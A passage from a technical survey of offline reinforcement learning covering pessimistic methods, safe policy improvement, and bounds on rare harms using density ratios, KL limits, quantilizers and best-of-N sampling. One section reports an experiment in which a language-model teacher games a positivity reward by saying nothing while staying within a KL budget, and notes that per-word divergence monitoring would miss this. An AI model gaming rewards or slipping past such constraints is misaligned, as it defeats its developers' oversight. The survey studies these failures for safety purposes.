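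The changes must be gradual because f is the worst case only for the current policy. Switching at once to the actions that f rates highest would give a new policy with a different worst case. Small changes ensure that the policies, on average over the rounds, do nearly as well as any fixed comparator.

PSPI is more practical, but its guarantee requires more data. Its proven bound on the loss shrinks as n^(−1/5) in general and as n^(−1/3) for linear functions, so halving the bound takes 32 or 8 times as many records instead of four. PSPI also needs a way to find the worst function for a given policy. With linear functions, this is a standard convex problem that is easy to solve. With neural networks, it becomes a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, which Jiang and Xie describe as difficult to tune, and deep-learning versions usually replace it with ordinary value updates that lose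 the guarantee. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from preferences about recorded behaviour, still uses version-space pessimism as its core algorithm.

### Sequences of decisions: a penalty at every step

A more direct approach subtracts a penalty at each situation and action. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call their version pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits a regression that predicts the immediate reward plus the penalised value of the next situation, and then subtracts an error margin:

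f⁻(s, a) = f̂(s, a) − b(s, a).

The learned policy takes the action with the highest f⁻, so the maximum that causes trouble in Q-learning remains, but it is taken over penalised values. Suppose treatment A from the example above is available at the second of two steps, along with the 100 rare treatments. Ordinary Q-learning would value this situation at 1 because of a lucky success and pass that value back to the first step, whereas PEVI would pass back 0.578.

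Jin and colleagues explain the benefit by dividing the loss of any such algorithm into three parts. One comes from estimation errors along the path of the learned policy, which they call *spurious correlation*: a poor trajectory may look good by chance and attract the algorithm. Another comes from estimation errors along the path of the best policy, which they call *intrinsic uncertainty*. The last is optimisation error, which disappears if the policy always takes the action with the highest f⁻. When every penalty is at least as large as the error it guards against, the algorithm never overestimates, so spurious correlation cannot add to the loss. Only the errors along the best policy's path are left. For a general comparator, the bound is

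J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σₜ γᵗ E[b(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the expectation follows the comparator policy. This is the 2b(c) of the single decision, added up over the steps.

The sum can become large even with good data. If each step subtracts the margin of 0.022 that came from 10,000 records, 20 steps without discounting would reduce an estimated success rate of 0.60 to a lower bound of about 0.15, which is a weak guarantee for a policy that may be excellent.

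PEVI requires less computation than the version-space method, because it needs only ordinary regression and an error margin for each prediction. The margin is the difficult part, since it must be valid at every situation and action. A table of situations and actions allows a margin based on counts. For linear functions, there is a formula:

b(s, a) = (β/√n) × √( φᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ ),

where φ and Σ_D are the feature vector and matrix from the previous section, and β depends on the number of features and the horizon. For neural networks, no comparable formula is known to be valid. The regression must also be able to represent its target after the algorithm has subtracted the penalties, and in the linear case this amounts to assuming that the environment itself is linear.

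The guarantee does not require the records to come from a single fixed policy. For example, doctors may have changed their practice as they learned, as long as each outcome depended only on the recorded situation and action. The guarantee fails if the doctors responded to an unrecorded sign of illness that also affected the outcome.

Penalising each step separately can be too pessimistic. In the earlier dose example, the data contain doses of 2 and 4 units, and a new policy gives half the patients nothing and half 6 units. The lowest plausible prediction comes from a steep line for patients on no drug and from a shallow line for patients on 6 units. PEVI applies both penalties, although no single line can be both steep and shallow. The version-space method has to use one line for all patients, so the errors largely cancel. The factor that multiplies the bound is √10, about 3.2, for PEVI and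 1 for the version-space method. For linear problems with d features and few actions, Xie and colleagues calculate that the guarantee for their method requires about d times fewer records than the guarantee for PEVI.

### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

For a single decision, pessimism is nearly optimal when the best action's coefficient C is at least 2, because pessimism's loss then matches Rashidinejad and colleagues' lower bound of order √(C/n) up to a logarithmic factor.

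When C is below 2, more than half of the records show the best action, and copying the most common action works better than pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected loss of this rule shrinks exponentially with n. If C is 1.5, two thirds of the records show the best action, and with 200 records the expected loss is less than 0.00001. Pessimism can approach this only if the penalty is so large that the algorithm in effect counts records and ignores rewards. It would then perform badly at larger values of C, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both ranges.

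Copying the most common action is a fragile rule, however. With several situations, C can be 1.5 even though a bad action is the most common one in half of the cases. Copying can then lose 0.5 however many records there are. Pessimism does not have this problem, and for S separate situations with one decision each (S at least 2) its loss is of the order of

√( S(C − 1)/n ) + S/n,

again apart from logarithms. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no method can do better for any value of C. The second term comes from situations where the data never show the best action. With 100 situations and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.01 if the data come from an expert (C = 1) and 0.11 if C is 2. The algorithm does not need to know which case it is in. It learns from expert data as quickly as imitation does, and it can still learn from worse data.

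For sequences of decisions, the open question was how the data requirement grows with the horizon. Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of SC/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) records to come within ε of the best policy, while their lower bound has only the third power of 1/(1 − γ). Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap. They prove that

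SC / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

records are enough, apart from logarithms, and that in the worst case no method can manage with fewer, if one uses a slightly smaller version of C in both results. For a process with a fixed number of steps H, the corresponding figure is H⁴SC/ε². Their algorithm is also a form of pessimistic value iteration. The improvement comes from a finer analysis and from penalties that depend on how much the outcomes vary, so that steps with predictable results get smaller penalties.

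Earlier methods had reached the same rate only for very large datasets. One needed on the order of H⁹SC records for an optimal guarantee, and H⁹ is about 500 billion when there are 20 steps. Li and colleagues removed this requirement.

Even an optimal method, meaning one that needs no more records in the worst case than any other method, can need a lot of data. With 1,000 situations, a coefficient of 5 and γ = 0.95, it needs on the order of 40 million records to come within 1 of the best return, on a scale from 0 to 20. The sepsis dataset has about 250,000 steps. The 40 million figure is for the hardest environment of that size. A real problem may be much easier, but a hospital cannot assume so without evidence.

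### Is pessimism the only optimal rule?

Jin and colleagues prove that PEVI is optimal in linear environments, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. They conclude that, given the dataset, "no other policies can do better." Xiao and colleagues dispute this kind of claim. They study rules for a single decision that pick the action with the highest value of

R̂(a) + α/√N(a).

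A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic, so that it favours actions with few records. Xiao and colleagues hold the number of records of each action fixed and judge each rule by its loss under the worst possible true rewards. All three kinds of rule are optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too far from zero. Every rule has a worst-case loss of at least the order of 1/√N_min, where N_min is the number of records of the least tried action.

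In the hospital example, each rare treatment has one record, so N_min is 1 and every rule has a bad worst case. The greedy and optimistic rules do worst when the rare treatments are poor, and pessimism does worst when they are excellent. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be close to the best in every problem. For any rule, there are problems where another worst-case-optimal rule does better by a factor that grows without limit as the data increase.

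These theorems are consistent with those of Rashidinejad and colleagues because the two papers consider different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues include problems where the data hardly contain the best action, while Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems where that action's coefficient is at most C. On the latter problems, a greedy rule can lose a constant amount, while the loss from a pessimistic rule shrinks as n grows. The advantage of pessimism therefore depends on the assumption that the data cover a good action.

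Xiao and colleagues give two reasons to prefer pessimism. First, they divide each rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value, so that a rule has to do well when the data contain good evidence about that action. On this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. Second, pessimism needs good data on only one good action, whereas optimism needs data covering all the actions that are worse than some good one. If half of 10 actions, chosen at random, have plentiful data, Xiao and colleagues' upper bound on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least 99.6%. With only two actions, the probability is at least 50%. Their simulations of the actual losses show the same pattern.

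Real records are not random in this way, because doctors mostly choose treatments they believe in. This should usually favour pessimism further. The opposite can happen if a field has settled on a poor treatment and seldom tries the alternatives. A pessimistic method will then keep recommending the poor treatment, and no theorem about coverage rules this out.

All the rules in Xiao and colleagues' comparison score each action only from its own records. If 100 rare treatments were each tried once and 90 succeeded, a statistician could pool the results and conclude that rare treatments are generally good. A pessimistic method could do the same if its set of candidate functions linked the treatments, so this weakness comes partly from treating the actions as unrelated.

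### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Jiang and Xie, drawing on work by Bhardwaj and colleagues, add that researchers should judge an algorithm by the measure it is designed to optimise. Pessimism maximises worst-case *return*. Xiao and colleagues measure worst-case *regret*, which is the shortfall from the best policy. In a known environment, these lead to the same choice, because the best policy's return is a constant. When several environments M are consistent with the data, the best policy and its return differ between them, and the two aims separate:

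- worst-case return: choose π to maximise the minimum over M of J_M(π);
- worst-case regret: choose π to minimise the maximum over M of [J_M(π\*_M) − J_M(π)], where π\*_M is the best policy in M.

Suppose the data show that the usual treatment succeeds between 38% and 42% of the time, but contain no information about the only alternative, a new treatment whose success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The usual treatment has the better worst-case return, 0.38 against 0, but also the larger worst-case regret. Staying with it loses up to 0.62 if the new treatment always works, whereas switching loses at most 0.42 if the new treatment never works. Minimising worst-case regret therefore favours the new treatment.

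Randomising reduces the worst-case regret further. If the hospital gives the new treatment to 60% of patients, the regret is at most about 0.25 in either case, but the guaranteed success rate falls from 38% to about 15%. A hospital that minimised regret would accept this drop because it counts a missed cure as heavily as a death caused by a bad treatment.

The disagreement arises only when there are few alternatives. With three unknown treatments instead of one, minimising regret also means choosing the usual treatment. In the worst case only one of the three works, and a hospital that chose among them at random would usually pick one that doesn't.

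Jiang and Xie treat the choice between the two measures as a matter of preference, so their reply to Xiao and colleagues only partly defends pessimism. Choosing the highest lower bound maximises worst-case return almost by definition, but this does not establish that return is the right thing to measure. Worst-case return is the more natural choice for a hospital whose first concern is to avoid making patients worse. In both measures, "worst case" refers to the worst environment that the data allow, and the return within that environment is still an average over patients.

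## How much harm can a policy close to the data do?

*Safe policy improvement* is the requirement that a new policy be no worse on average than current practice, which is called the *baseline*.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tests a new policy before it is deployed. The user sets a minimum expected return and an error rate δ. The algorithm uses one fifth of the trajectories to choose a candidate policy and the other four fifths to compute a lower confidence bound on its expected return by importance sampling. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays in use. The probability of approving a policy whose expected return is below the minimum is at most δ.

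The test allows only one candidate, because testing two on the same data could double the error rate, and testing thousands would make the result worthless. Repeating the whole procedure also raises the risk of error. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original figure of 2δ, showing that the probability of at least one wrong approval over k rounds can reach kδ. Ten rounds at δ = 5% could mean a 50% chance of at least one wrong approval.

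In a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, the strictest version of the test approved improvements with 900 trajectories but never with 50. An approximate version, which estimates the error by resampling the data, could approve them with as few as 50. The rate of wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% in every experiment, although the test allowed 5%. But the test weights whole trajectories, so the curse of horizon applies again when treatments are long. It also assumes that future patients will arrive and respond as past ones did.

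### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

A less drastic approach changes the baseline only where the records justify it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold N, their algorithm, SPIBB, copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the best of the actions that meet the threshold.

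Suppose 100 records of one situation show treatment A 50 times, B 30, C 15 and D 5, and the threshold is 20 records. C and D keep their shares of 15% and 5%. The other 80% goes to A or B, whichever has the higher estimated value. Even if D succeeded in all five cases by luck, its share stays at 5%.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

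ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N) log(2S|A|2^S / δ) ) − (estimated gain).

Here S is the number of situations and |A| the number of actions. One of their test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four moves, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With the threshold of 20 they used there and δ = 5%, the first term is about 128, so the theorem doesn't rule out any outcome. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records for each square and move.

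The algorithm did far better than its theorem. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each problem, trained a policy on each, and looked at the average of the worst 1%. On the grid, ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline, with a slight exception for low thresholds on the smallest datasets. (These are the worst training runs, each scored by its average return. They say nothing about the worst-treated patients under a single policy.)

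A variant of SPIBB is also allowed to reduce the probability of rarely recorded actions. It loses the guarantee, but in the experiments it was usually safer than the original. This is because a competent baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the rarely recorded ones are mostly bad. When a random policy collected the data, the original did slightly better.

The gap between theory and practice has narrowed but not closed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives tighter formulas for the threshold and the slack, but *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data needed for each situation and action as substantial. Counting also fails when situations rarely repeat. With free text or images, nearly every count would be 1, and SPIBB would return the baseline. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that the standard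 methods take situations as given and do not learn which ones are alike. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues avoided this problem by counting nearby positions as partly the same, which requires knowing which positions should count as nearby.

### Comparing every policy with the baseline

The form of pessimism described in the previous section can choose a policy worse than the baseline. Suppose a hospital recently switched to treatment A, which is now the baseline, but most of its records come from the older treatment B. The data are consistent with a success rate of 50–70% for A and 52–58% for B. Pessimism picks B because its lower bound is higher, even though A is probably better and switching back to B could lower the success rate by as much as 18 percentage points.

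*Relative pessimism* takes the worst case of the difference from the baseline. In the worst case B is 18 points below A, and A is of course never below itself, so the hospital stays with A. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea with the behaviour policy as the baseline. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to any baseline, including one that takes actions missing from the data. Write π_b for the baseline, π̂ for the learned policy, and M for an environment consistent with the data. Then

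J(π̂) − J(π_b) ≥ min_M [J_M(π̂) − J_M(π_b)]

≥ min_M [J_M(π_b) − J_M(π_b)] = 0.

The first line holds if the true environment is among those the algorithm considers. The second holds because the algorithm chose the policy π̂ with the best worst case, and the baseline was one of the options.

The proof does not depend on coverage. With little data, many environments remain possible, and every departure from the baseline looks risky in at least one of them, so the algorithm keeps the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of five cells. The data contain only walks to the left end, which gives a reward of 0.1, while the baseline always walks to the right end, which gives a reward of 1. Ordinary offline methods learn to go left. Relative pessimism keeps going right, because in some possible environment turning back would forfeit a large reward. It would also go right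 if the right end gave no reward, in which case the guarantee would still hold but the policy would be useless.

The result therefore depends on which baseline the user names. If the hospital had named B as its baseline, switching to A would have meant a worst-case loss of 8 points, so the hospital would have stayed with B. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept this and treat the baseline as part of the definition of the goal.

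A learned policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline only under several conditions, one of which is that the learner can represent the baseline. On eight robot-hand datasets, recorded from human demonstrators or partly from programs trained to copy them, Cheng and colleagues' algorithm did worse than the behaviour policy at every setting they tried. In one task the demonstrators scored 86.1 and the learned policy scored 0.1. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the humans' actions depended on what had happened earlier, so no policy based only on the current situation could reproduce them. Doctors who react to a patient's colour or to a conversation with the family would create the same problem, since the records contain neither.

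The algorithm must also find the worst case, which is hard with neural networks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the search is too weak. They tested 14 datasets with a near-expert baseline that often acted outside the data. The learned policy was clearly better than the baseline on 5 datasets and statistically indistinguishable or better on all 14. With finite data, Cheng and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the learned policy is not much worse than the baseline, allowing a shortfall that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

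### Three bounds on a rare harm

The policy from the first section that saves 200 patients in 10,000 and kills 20 others would satisfy all of these guarantees. Keeping a policy close to the reference policy offers a different protection, because it limits how often the policy can do things the reference policy almost never does. We can calculate this limit without knowing in advance what the harm is.

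Let q be the probability of a harmful event under the reference policy π_ref, and p its probability under the new policy π. For a language model, the event could be that the response recommends a lethal dose. Let r = π/π_ref be the density ratio of a response, and let the sums below run over the harmful responses.

If no ratio exceeds M, then

p = Σ r π_ref ≤ M Σ π_ref = Mq.

If the average density ratio is C, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

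p = Σ r π_ref ≤ √(Σ r² π_ref) × √(Σ π_ref) ≤ √(Cq),

because the sum of r² π_ref over all responses is C.

For a KL divergence of K, sort all responses into two groups, harmful and harmless. Grouping can only reduce the divergence, so

K ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ p log(1/q) − log 2.

The last step holds because p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) is never less than −log 2, and the term it leaves out is never negative. Rearranging gives

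p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/q).

The table shows the formulas' values for M = 1,000, C = 1,000 and K = 10 nats, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms.

| Probability under the reference policy | Limit from maximum ratio | Limit from average ratio | Limit from KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 3.2% | 77% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.003% | 39% |

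Making the harm a thousand times rarer lowers the limit from the maximum ratio by a factor of 1,000, the limit from the average ratio by a factor of about 32, and the limit from KL by only about a third.

A policy can actually reach the KL figure. If it gives the one-in-a-million response 76% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy, its KL divergence is almost exactly 10 nats. The comparison slightly favours the ratios, because capping either one at 1,000 keeps the KL divergence below 6.9 nats, which is stricter than a limit of 10. But even a KL limit of 6.9 nats allows the response up to 55% of the time. Guaranteeing at most 0.1% through KL alone would require a divergence below about 0.006 nats, which leaves almost no room for learning.

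These are limits, and a policy 10 nats from the reference may differ from it only in being more polite. The harmful response becomes frequent only if training rewards it, for instance because the reward model is flawed or the data is mislabeled.

### Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling

Some methods limit the maximum ratio by construction. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. It ranks actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction f of the reference policy's probability, and picks among those actions in proportion to their probability under that policy. Each action it keeps becomes 1/f times as likely as under the reference policy, and all others drop to zero, so the maximum ratio is 1/f. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference policy, for any measure of harm that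 is never negative, and a 0.001-quantilizer raises the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 0.1%.

Taylor also proves that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. Suppose we know only that the true cost has a small average under the reference policy. In the worst case, all of the cost falls on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor relative to that policy, so limiting the worst case means capping this factor. With a cap of 1/f, we get the highest estimated value by multiplying the reference probabilities of the best-ranked actions by 1/f, starting from the top, until they sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

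*Best-of-N sampling* is a common way to get a similar effect from a language model. The system draws N responses from the reference policy and outputs the one that a reward model scores highest. It can output a particular response only if that response is among the N samples, which happens with a probability of at most N times its original one. The maximum ratio is therefore at most N. For a harmful event,

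p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^N ≤ Nq,

however badly the reward model misjudges it.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. If no two responses tie, a response that beats a share u of the reference policy's responses has a density ratio of Nu^(N−1). With N = 1,000, the ratio averages about 500 over the selected responses, and the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 nats. If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, the KL divergence alone limits its probability after selection to 48%, and the average ratio alone limits it to 2.2%. The sampling procedure guarantees a limit of 0.1%. Two policies with the same KL divergence can carry very different risks, depending on how training produced them.

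A cap on the ratio restricts excellent responses as much as terrible ones. If the reference policy finds an excellent treatment plan once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 will find it at most once in a thousand runs. Finding it reliably would require a ratio near a million, and a cap that high would not protect against equally rare harms. MIRI adds that the choice of reference distribution is crucial, and that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

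### When the harm is common, or builds up over many steps

All three bounds are useful only when q is small. Of the sepsis patients in the first section, 21% died, so even a maximum ratio of 5 gives a limit above 100%. For harms that are already frequent, a hospital has to rely on estimates of average return instead.

A claim that q is small also needs evidence. If n independent records contain no case of the harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on q is about 3/n. Even if none of the 19,275 sepsis stays contained the harm, the bound would be about one in 6,400. At that bound, a ratio cap of 1,000 would guarantee only that the probability of harm stays below about 16%. Showing with the same confidence that q is below one in a million would take about three million records with no cases.

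Deleting the harmful records does not make q zero either. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a policy to data that contains no unsafe situations, but notes that the policy may still give some probability to situations outside the data. It therefore does not treat the policy as safe to run.

The bounds apply to one decision at a time. If each decision has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful event, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent decisions is 63%. Under the reference policy, where the chance per decision is one in a million, it is 0.1%.

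Sequences are a harder problem because the ratios at each step multiply, as they did in importance sampling. If a harm takes 20 particular choices in a row, a policy with a ratio of only 2 at each step can raise its probability from about one in a million to 1. Keeping the ratio for the whole trajectory below 1,000 limits the ratio at each step to 1.41 for 20 steps and 1.007 for 1,000 steps.

A limit therefore gives more protection when a method applies it to whole plans rather than to each step. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately at each of six steps can make a sequence a million times more likely, while one that chooses among complete six-step plans can make it at most 10 times more likely. Likewise, best-of-N is much safer when it selects among whole responses than when it selects each word. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and compounding across steps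 is one reason to expect this.

The multiplication does not always apply. If a single recorded situation and action is enough to identify the harm, such as a huge dose given to a patient with failing kidneys, the occupancy ratio directly limits how often the harm occurs. A pair that makes up one in a million steps in the data makes up at most C^π in a million under the new policy, where C^π is the maximum ratio from the section on coverage. C^π can stay small over long horizons. This limit does not help when steps that are harmless alone are dangerous in combination.

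### Closeness to an imitator is weaker than closeness to people

So far, q has been the probability of harm under the reference policy. A developer may trust the people whose behaviour the data record, but the reference policy in training is usually a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to this model gives little assurance that it will stay close to the people's behaviour.

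Training an imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to what people do. A KL penalty makes KL(policy ‖ imitator) small. Neither limits KL(policy ‖ people), which can be infinite even when the other two are close to zero. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator, from uncertainty alone, gives it a probability of one in 10,000. The imitator is still an excellent model by the usual measure, with an error of 0.0001 nats, but the harm bounds must set q to one in 10,000. With a budget of 10 nats, the KL bound on the action's probability exceeds 100%. Best-of-1,000 sampling limits that probability to 10%, so a better measure of distance does not remove the problem.

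Cohen and colleagues add a theorem about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any event that has never happened before, each program that explains the data has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues maximum reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs because they have made the same predictions so far. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the imitator must give the switch a weight of about one in a million. A policy that makes the switch then incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 nats for diverging from the imitator, however long it continues to pursue reward.

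More training data help very little. They make some new events familiar, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem applies only to an idealised learner that no computer can run, and it shows only that a harmful policy close to the data exists, not that training would find it.

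Their experiment used Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, both as the reference policy and to play a student. The trained policy played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. A hard limit kept the KL divergence over a whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the silence began, the reference policy also gave continued silence a high probability, so most of the divergence came from the first few turns. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only some of the time. An automated judge, GPT-3.5, preferred the reference policy's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% with the 10-nat one.

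Making conversations longer while keeping the total budget fixed left the share of empty responses about the same at 10 nats and raised it at 20, even though the divergence per word was lower. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per word would miss this.

Cohen and colleagues read the result as evidence against the imitator. A policy that always shows some behaviour can stay within 10 nats of the imitator only if the imitator gives that behaviour a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000, and they doubt that so many real conversations contain a teacher who keeps saying nothing. But this bound holds only for behaviour that appears every time, and the 10-nat teachers were only partly silent. For behaviour in half of all conversations, a 10-nat budget allows a probability as low as one in two billion. The 20-nat teachers were more consistent, but 20 nats allow constant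 silence even if it occurs in only one conversation in 485 million, so a perfect imitator might have permitted it too. To tell whether the imitator was bad or the budget too loose, one would have to count the silent teachers in the training text, and Cohen and colleagues only guess at that number.

The experiment shows that a budget of 10 or 20 nats can be enough to replace ordinary behaviour with a simple and unwanted pattern. The elementary argument holds without the experiment. The q in the harm bounds has to come from the model, for example by sampling from it millions of times, because records of careful people are evidence about those people.

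Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people assigns it. If three plausible models give a dose 2%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it zero. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the people's, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as the same limit relative to them. An action that people never take stays at zero, but if people take an action once in a million times, a limit of 10 nats still allows a policy to take it with a probability of up to 77%.

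The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 wherever the models disagree, and the system asks a human to decide with the remaining probability. In theory, these requests become rare as the answers accumulate. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model, and with a fixed dataset no human is available to answer the requests.

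## Is coverage enough on its own?

For sequences of decisions, the guarantees for pessimism assume Bellman completeness as well as coverage. Ordinary prediction needs only *realizability*, which means that the set of candidate functions contains the true one. For sequences of decisions, realizability and good coverage together can still be too little to learn anything useful.

### Divergence with unlimited data

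Fitted value iteration estimates values by repeated regression. Each round computes the target r + γf(next situation) for every record, where f is the current estimate, and fits a new function to those targets. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this procedure can diverge even with infinite data, exact regression and a one-parameter class of linear functions that contains the true value function.

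This can happen even in a small process with two situations and no rewards, where the policy moves from either situation to the second one. Because there are no rewards, both true values are 0. The candidate functions give the first situation a value of v and the second a value of 2v, so the function with v = 0 is exactly right. Half the records come from each situation. If the process starts in the first situation and γ is 0.95, the policy's coverage coefficient is only 1.9.

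Suppose the first estimate is v = 1. The target is then 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 in both situations. No candidate gives both situations the same value unless v = 0, and the closest fit is v = 1.14. This moves the estimates from 1 and 2 to 1.14 and 2.28, further from the true values. Each round multiplies v by 1.14, so after 50 rounds v is about 700. If 95% of the records came from the second situation, as they would under the policy itself, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the estimates would shrink towards zero.

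### Bellman completeness

The regression in each round tries to reproduce the one-step update

(T^π f)(s, a) = E[ r + γ f(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next situation and the policy π chooses a′. A class F is *Bellman complete* if T^π f belongs to F for every f in F. The class in the example is not complete, because the update of (1, 2) is (1.9, 1.9). A class that lets the two values vary independently is complete, and with it the error shrinks by 5% per round.

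Enlarging the class solved the problem in this case, but it can also make a complete class incomplete. A class that contains only the true function (0, 0) is complete, because updating the true function leaves it unchanged. If we add the wrong candidate (1, 2), the class must also contain (1.9, 1.9), then (1.805, 1.805), and so on, to be complete. In ordinary regression, a richer class never moves the best candidate further from the truth, but here a larger neural network may violate completeness more than a smaller one. Jiang and Xie give this as one reason that choosing between models is hard in offline learning.

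Some environments with a known linear structure satisfy completeness. One can also construct a nearly complete class from a list of possible environments by repeatedly adding the update of every candidate function under every environment on the list. But assuming that a list contains the true environment is stronger than assuming that a list contains the true value function.

Methods that minimise the Bellman error directly do not use rounds of regression, so they cannot diverge in this way. They still need completeness, or something similar, to correct for the natural variation in outcomes. This correction would be unnecessary if the data included two independent outcomes from the same starting point. A simulator can provide both, but a hospital cannot treat the same patient twice from the same moment.

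### Impossibility theorems

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and bounded density ratios are not enough for any algorithm. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved a related result for linear features in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) then proved the conjecture itself in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility result to datasets of complete trajectories in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*. In the table, H is the number of steps, S the number of situations and d the number of features. The last column omits constants.

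| Theorem | What the data cover | What the candidate functions include | Records needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every direction of the features, equally well | The true value function of every policy, all linear in the features | (d/2)^H |
| Foster and colleagues, any data | Every policy, with a maximum ratio of 16 | The true value function of every policy, in a class of two functions | S^(1/3) |
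| Foster and colleagues, data generated by policies | Every policy, with a maximum ratio of C | The same | The smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)) |
| Jia and colleagues | The evaluated policy, with a maximum ratio of order H³, in complete trajectories | The true value function of that policy, in a small class | Exponential in H |

In the construction by Wang and colleagues, the policy passes through a special situation at every step, but the data contain only ordinary ones. Because values are linear in the features, the value of the special situation is √(d/2) times that of an ordinary one, where d is the number of features. An error at the last step therefore grows by this factor at every step back to the start. The recorded rewards at the last step are all +1 or −1. With 20 features and 10 steps, the policy's return is 1 if these rewards average 0.00001 and 0 if they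 average zero. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 10 billion records, yet C_lin, the coefficient for linear models from the section on coverage, is only 20 at each step. With a single step, ordinary least squares would need only a moderate number of records.

The density ratio in this construction is infinite because the special situations never appear in the data. The theorem therefore shows that feature coverage is insufficient without completeness, but it does not settle whether bounded density ratios would be enough.

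### How good coverage can hide the answer

Foster and colleagues settled that question with a construction that translates easily into medical terms. A hospital can give treatment A, which is known to be worth 3/8, or treatment B, which puts the patient into one of a very large number of intermediate conditions. The records are isolated steps. Some show which condition followed treatment B, and others show what happened to a patient who was already in some condition. The latter also include conditions that B never causes. Two versions of the world are possible:

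| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the conditions that B can cause | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of recovery from those conditions | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of a third outcome, Z, from the other conditions | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded outcomes: recovery, Z, no recovery | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |
| Better treatment | A | B |

The recorded outcomes have the same frequencies in both worlds. Knowing the value of Z would be enough to tell which world is the true one, but the data do not contain it. This gap does not affect the coverage coefficient because no policy leads to Z. The example needs only two candidate value functions. One gives every intermediate condition a value of 1/4 and the other gives each of them 1/2, since the value of Z is 1/3 in the first world and 1 in the second.

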